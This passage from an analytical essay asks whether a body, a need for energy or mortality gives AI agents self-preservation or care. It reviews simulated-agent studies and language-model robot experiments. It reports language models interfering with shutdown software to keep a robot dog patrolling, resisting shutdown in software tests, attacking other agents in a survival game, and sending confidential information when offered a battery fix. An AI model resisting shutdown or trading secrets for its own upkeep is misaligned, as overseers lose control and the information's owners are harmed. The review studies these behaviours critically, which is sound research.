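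A more direct reply is that people learn about the world through their bodies, yet some still spend their lives accumulating money, extending an empire or trying to prove one theorem after another. Grounding therefore doesn't rule out open-ended goals. This reply doesn't answer the argument from representation, since nobody doubts that people can represent their own deaths. Similarly, feedback from software tools shows how an agent could have subgoals without a body, but it doesn't show whether the subgoals of an agent with a body would be modest.

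Research on the brain suggests how a grounded agent can come to have goals far removed from its immediate surroundings. Rats have neurons that are active in particular places as they explore. When researchers taught rats to hold down a lever until a rising tone reached a target pitch, some of the same neurons responded at particular pitches. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues also cite a study in which people learned how competent and popular various fictional characters were. When they judged the characters, a brain region involved in navigation showed a pattern similar to the one it shows when people move through space. On this evidence, brains can reuse navigation circuits to think about things nobody can touch, and goals could be about those things too.

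A defender of the argument could answer that people get their open-ended goals from language and culture, and that most animals have nothing like them. This may be true, and the argument would then still hold for robots like those Brooks built. It would be much weaker for robots built on language models, which learn the words people use for their ambitions before they learn to use their arms. Learning through a body also doesn't prevent people from giving a robot a goal without a stopping point. For example, a robot that learned what a paperclip was by bending wire could still have the goal of making as many as possible.

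Lynn and colleagues' account could cover even these cases by treating a mathematician's search for proofs as a very distant refinement of keeping the body in order. But the mathematician may skip meals and sleep to finish a proof, and may then immediately start on another. If goals like this count as refinements of a bodily need, we cannot tell from a goal's bodily origin how much an agent will do to achieve it or when it will stop.

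## Experiments with simulated bodies and robots

Only a few experiments have given an AI system a body, a need for energy or a way to die, and most used simulations. Each is relevant to one or two of the views about embodiment.

### Noticing a partner's need

Kingson Man and Damasio proposed that robots should have a survival drive, and Man later helped test part of that idea. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained simulated agents whose only reward came from bringing their energy closer to a set point. They based the simplest world on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to its partner, which can only wait. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, and it stays there until it eats. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps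 in a row.

Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the agent with the food, 20 times each.

| Could it see the partner's energy? | Did the partner's drive count towards its own? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
| No | Yes, at half weight | It passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes, at half weight | It passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low |

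In a second world, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to the partner at the other. In one test it also had to infer the partner's energy from outward signs, which stood in for facial expressions. Both stayed alive for about 350 steps when the agent only observed the partner, and for between about 2,100 and 2,800 when the partner's drive counted towards the agent's own. Energy in this world falls by 0.003 per step, and an agent fails when its energy is 1 unit away from its set point, so a partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps. The agent that only observed therefore did almost nothing to keep its partner alive.

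Counting the partner's drive at half the weight of its own was enough to make an agent give up food it needed, because the drive in this world is the square of the shortfall. Suppose a meal is worth 0.1, the agent is short by 0.1 and the partner is short by 0.5. If the agent eats, its total drive is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125. If it passes the meal to the partner, the total is 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.09, which is better because it is lower. If the agent is short by 0.3 instead, eating is slightly better, with a total of 0.165 compared with 0.17 for passing.

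These results support Man and Damasio's original proposal, which included a separate rule for empathy, more than the later suggestion that vulnerability alone could produce care. The agents were vulnerable and could see what their partner needed, but they didn't help until the researchers linked the two drives.

A defender of the later suggestion could object that the partner in these two worlds had nothing to offer in return. Yoshida and Man also built a world where both agents could move around and fetch food. At each step, each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each agent therefore had some reason to keep its partner alive, but again the agents learned to help only when their drives were linked. Accidents were so rare that an agent might have received help in return too late to affect what it learned. The experiment shows that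 care doesn't arise easily from shared danger, but care might still arise in a world where agents needed each other often.

The agents also relied on being alike to read each other's signs. Each learned how its own energy showed outwardly and assumed that its partner's showed the same way, which was correct because Yoshida and Man gave them identical signs. A robot that made the same assumption about people could badly misread them.

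Runs in these worlds ended when either agent failed, which might have given an agent a hidden reason to keep its partner alive. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removed that reason by letting runs continue after the partner's death. The agent was a small hand-written controller that chose actions only by their predicted effect on its own internal state. In a one-step test, the agent had 0.55 units of energy and its partner had 0.20. The agent switched from eating food to passing it to its partner when the partner's distress counted about 0.91 times as much as its own. Passing left the agent with 0.54 units instead of 0.79, and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the link that made the partner's distress count, or fed the wrong energy reading into it.

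A strong link didn't guarantee a rescue. In a longer task where the agent had to carry food past a hazard, it helped at every tested link strength from 0.25 upwards if staying alive used little energy, but at no strength up to 1 if staying alive used more. Sanyal also acknowledges that with the link cut, nothing in this controller lets the partner's state affect the agent's choice. The design therefore guaranteed that observation alone would fail, so the learned agents provide better evidence on that point.

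### Survival without a survival reward

Rubén Moreno-Bote's group in Barcelona studied agents that received no reward for eating or staying alive. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, gave them the aim of keeping their future as varied as possible. At each step, the agent earns:

α × H(A | s) + β × H(S′ | s, a)

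The first H is the uncertainty about which action the agent will take in its present state, and the second is the uncertainty about the state that follows. The designers choose the weights α and β. Later steps count for less. Unlike empowerment, this measure includes variety that the agent doesn't control.

If α is 1 and β is 0, an agent that uses nine possible moves equally often receives a reward of ln 9, or about 2.2, per step. Once it is dead, only one thing can happen, so it receives no more reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that the framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". Survival is a means to an end here, as it is for the coffee robot, because the agent has to be alive to keep moving.

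In a simulated four-room building with food in every room, such an agent wandered through all the rooms but went almost directly to food when its energy was low. An agent that moved at random starved before it had explored much. The journal version of *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* also describes a mouse that ran from a cat when it had plenty of energy but risked being caught when it was close to starving. A simulated four-legged robot likewise walked straight to food before it could starve and then resumed wandering.

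The group compared the mouse with a second one that was rewarded only for each step it stayed alive, and adjusted the second so that both lived about equally long. The second mouse spent more time near the food and nearly always circled the obstacle in the same direction, while the first went both ways. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its variety-seeking agent travelled between two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active inference agent with a comparable lifespan.

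These experiments support the cost view. A need for energy, a risk of death and a goal that takes time were enough to produce self-preservation, even though the goal included no term for survival. The experiments also show that we can infer little about why an agent survives from how long it survives, since two agents with the same body and lifespan can have different goals. But the designers chose a goal that an agent can never complete. An agent with one delivery to make would have had much less reason to look for food.

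Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also describe what they call a basic form of altruism. An agent could press a lever to open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet but didn't restrict the agent. With β at 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, because using the lever added variety to its actions. With β at 1, it nearly always left the fence open, giving up some variety in its own actions because the pet's movements now counted towards its goal.

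The designers supplied the link, as in Yoshida and Man's experiment. The concern is also strange, because the agent gained from the pet's movements due to their unpredictability. It would have gained nothing from a pet that stayed in one place, and the same weight could attract an agent to a room where its own movements had random results.

### Language models that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models in a grid world where moving uses 2 units of energy per step and standing still uses 1. An agent dies when its energy runs out. It can gather food, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The agents received these rules but no instruction to survive.

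When food was plentiful, agents shared and reproduced without being told to, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked occasionally. Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. In a separate test, they told an agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was either safe or crossed a poison zone, and they warned the agent that it would "die soon" if it stepped into the poison.

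| Model | Attacked when there was no food | Shared when there was no food | Followed the treasure task on a safe path | Followed it through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
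| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami see the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts, which they think the models picked up from human writing. The convergence thesis doesn't explain the attacks well, because the agents had no task that required them to stay alive. Imitation is a better explanation, because the instructions described a world of dying and killing, and some models wrote in character. One added "No hard feelings" when it announced an attack.

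Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may therefore have reflected a real instinct rather than strategic play. But the sentence could also have changed the kind of story the model was continuing, and it made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials of each kind. If so, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would occur about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

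The poison test has a different problem, because the poison seems to have killed the robots before they reached the treasure. The three models that always complied averaged only 6.7 on the measure of progress north, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe path. A robot whose only goal was the treasure would also have stayed out, since it would have gained nothing by dying halfway. Researchers could test whether a model valued survival for its own sake by using a poison that killed only after the robot had delivered the treasure. A robot whose only goal was the treasure should then go in.

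Energy also gives the agents in this world only a very limited kind of body. A model's reasoning worked as well with 1 unit as with 300, and the model itself kept running on a server after its character died. *The Energy Society* (2026) ties energy slightly more closely to the model's own operation by deducting some for each token (a piece of text) an agent writes, and more for larger models. It deactivates an agent whose energy runs out, though other agents can still donate energy to it. But its instructions make survival the agents' primary motivation, so their efforts to stay active don't show that survival arose as a means to another goal.

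*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) also gives its agent a built-in motive to maintain its health. The agent's health steadily declines while it learns how a partner responds to requests, and it is rewarded for reducing a homeostatic drive.

### Language models in robots

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that controlled a robot dog and was told to patrol a room. When the dog's camera showed a person pressing a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", the model sometimes interfered with the shutdown software. It resisted in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Telling the model to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

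The lower rate in the physical trials doesn't show that a real body made the model more compliant. If the true rate were 52% in both cases, the model would still resist in three or fewer of ten trials about 14% of the time. Software-only tests don't give a clear baseline either. Schlatter et al. (2026) report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models resisted in up to 97% of runs even when instructed not to interfere, while others resisted far less.

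The result fits the cost view, since shutdown would stop the robot dog from finishing its patrol, just as it would stop a program from finishing its maths problems. But unclear instructions could also explain it, because *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* found that resistance in the maths test vanished once the instructions gave shutdown clear priority. The dog's body contributed little. The model used the camera to learn about the threat, but the interference Palisade describes took place in software.

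Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, had language models control a small wheeled robot. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) asked the models to find a package, work out which bag contained butter and deliver it to someone in the office. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs, while people controlling the same robot remotely averaged 95%. In one task the recipient had left the place marked on the map, and no model detected this.

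The models also showed little knowledge of the robot's body. One drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Another went to photograph some stairs as a warning and drove off the edge. These failures support the prediction that systems without much sensorimotor grounding will choose physical means badly. However, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further for robotics completed only 27%, so a moderate amount of such training didn't help. The gap between the two Gemini models is small, at four runs out of 30. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

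Sharrock and colleagues also tested whether a threat to the robot's power supply would make a model misbehave. They let the battery run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but gave the laptop's location. Sharrock and colleagues don't report making the same requests with a full battery, so it's unclear whether the threat made any difference.

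The researchers got the idea when the charging dock failed while they were setting up the experiment, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried repeatedly to reconnect with 19% of its battery left. It wrote pages of increasingly wild text, including a song about docking and a line from HAL, the computer that refuses an order in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An agent trying to preserve itself as a means to another goal would have done better to keep asking for help. The HAL line suggests that the model was imitating fiction. The researchers couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models.

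### What a decisive comparison would need

None of these experiments compares the same agent with and without a body while keeping its goal and abilities the same. Palisade's robot dog had a different task from the programs in the maths test, and the two simulated mice had the same body but different goals. If a robot resists shutdown less often than a program, the reason may be that it has less to lose, is worse at resisting or understood its instructions differently.

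A better experiment would give one trained agent the same job in two set-ups. In the first, it makes deliveries with a robot whose battery runs down, and a low battery blurs the camera and slows the wheels. In the second, it directs deliveries from a server with a computing allowance that runs down at the same rate, and a low allowance causes equivalent delays. In both, running out ends the job permanently. The researchers would match each robot run with a server run in which every loss and threat comes at the same time. If a body affects self-protection only through these losses and threats, the agent should protect itself equally often in both set-ups.

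Experiments could test which features of a body, if any, affect an agent's subgoals. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent sensitive if the world can change its sensors, limbs or decision-making, mortal if it can enter a state from which it can't recover, and vulnerable to the extent that its sensitivity puts it at risk. An experimenter could vary these properties separately. For example, a battery that ends the run when empty but never affects the camera or wheels makes a robot mortal without making it more sensitive.

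The researchers would also have to check the agent's abilities, since a robot that can't reach its switch looks the same as one that has no reason to. Before introducing any threat, they could ask the agent to carry out the protective step and adjust the difficulty until it succeeded equally often in each set-up. They would need more trials than Palisade had with the physical dog. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 52%, they would need nearly 80 runs in each set-up.

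Keeping the goal the same is harder, because two agents can learn different goals from the same rewards. Varying the risk of shutdown would help to reveal such a difference. If an agent took precautions that prevented more deliveries than they were likely to save, and did so only after training in a fragile body, it might value survival for its own sake. Researchers would first have to rule out that it had overestimated the risk.

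To test whether vulnerability leads to care, researchers could train fragile and sturdy agents in a world where cooperation is often useful, without linking the agents' drives. They would then introduce a partner that could never return a favour and whose death wouldn't end the run. If only the fragile agents helped this partner, that would be much better evidence that vulnerability leads to care than any experiment has provided so far.

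A test of grounding would need an unlabelled threat. Palisade's button had its purpose written on it, so a model trained only on text could understand it by reading. A technician's hand moving towards a plug would be a harder test. Researchers could use it to compare an agent that had learned by moving a robot with one that had learned only from text and pictures.

Comparing two agents in this way would not settle whether only living bodies have something to preserve, because both would be machines that people had built and maintained. Settling this would require a machine that continually produced its own parts, which Froese and Ziemke thought impractical to build.
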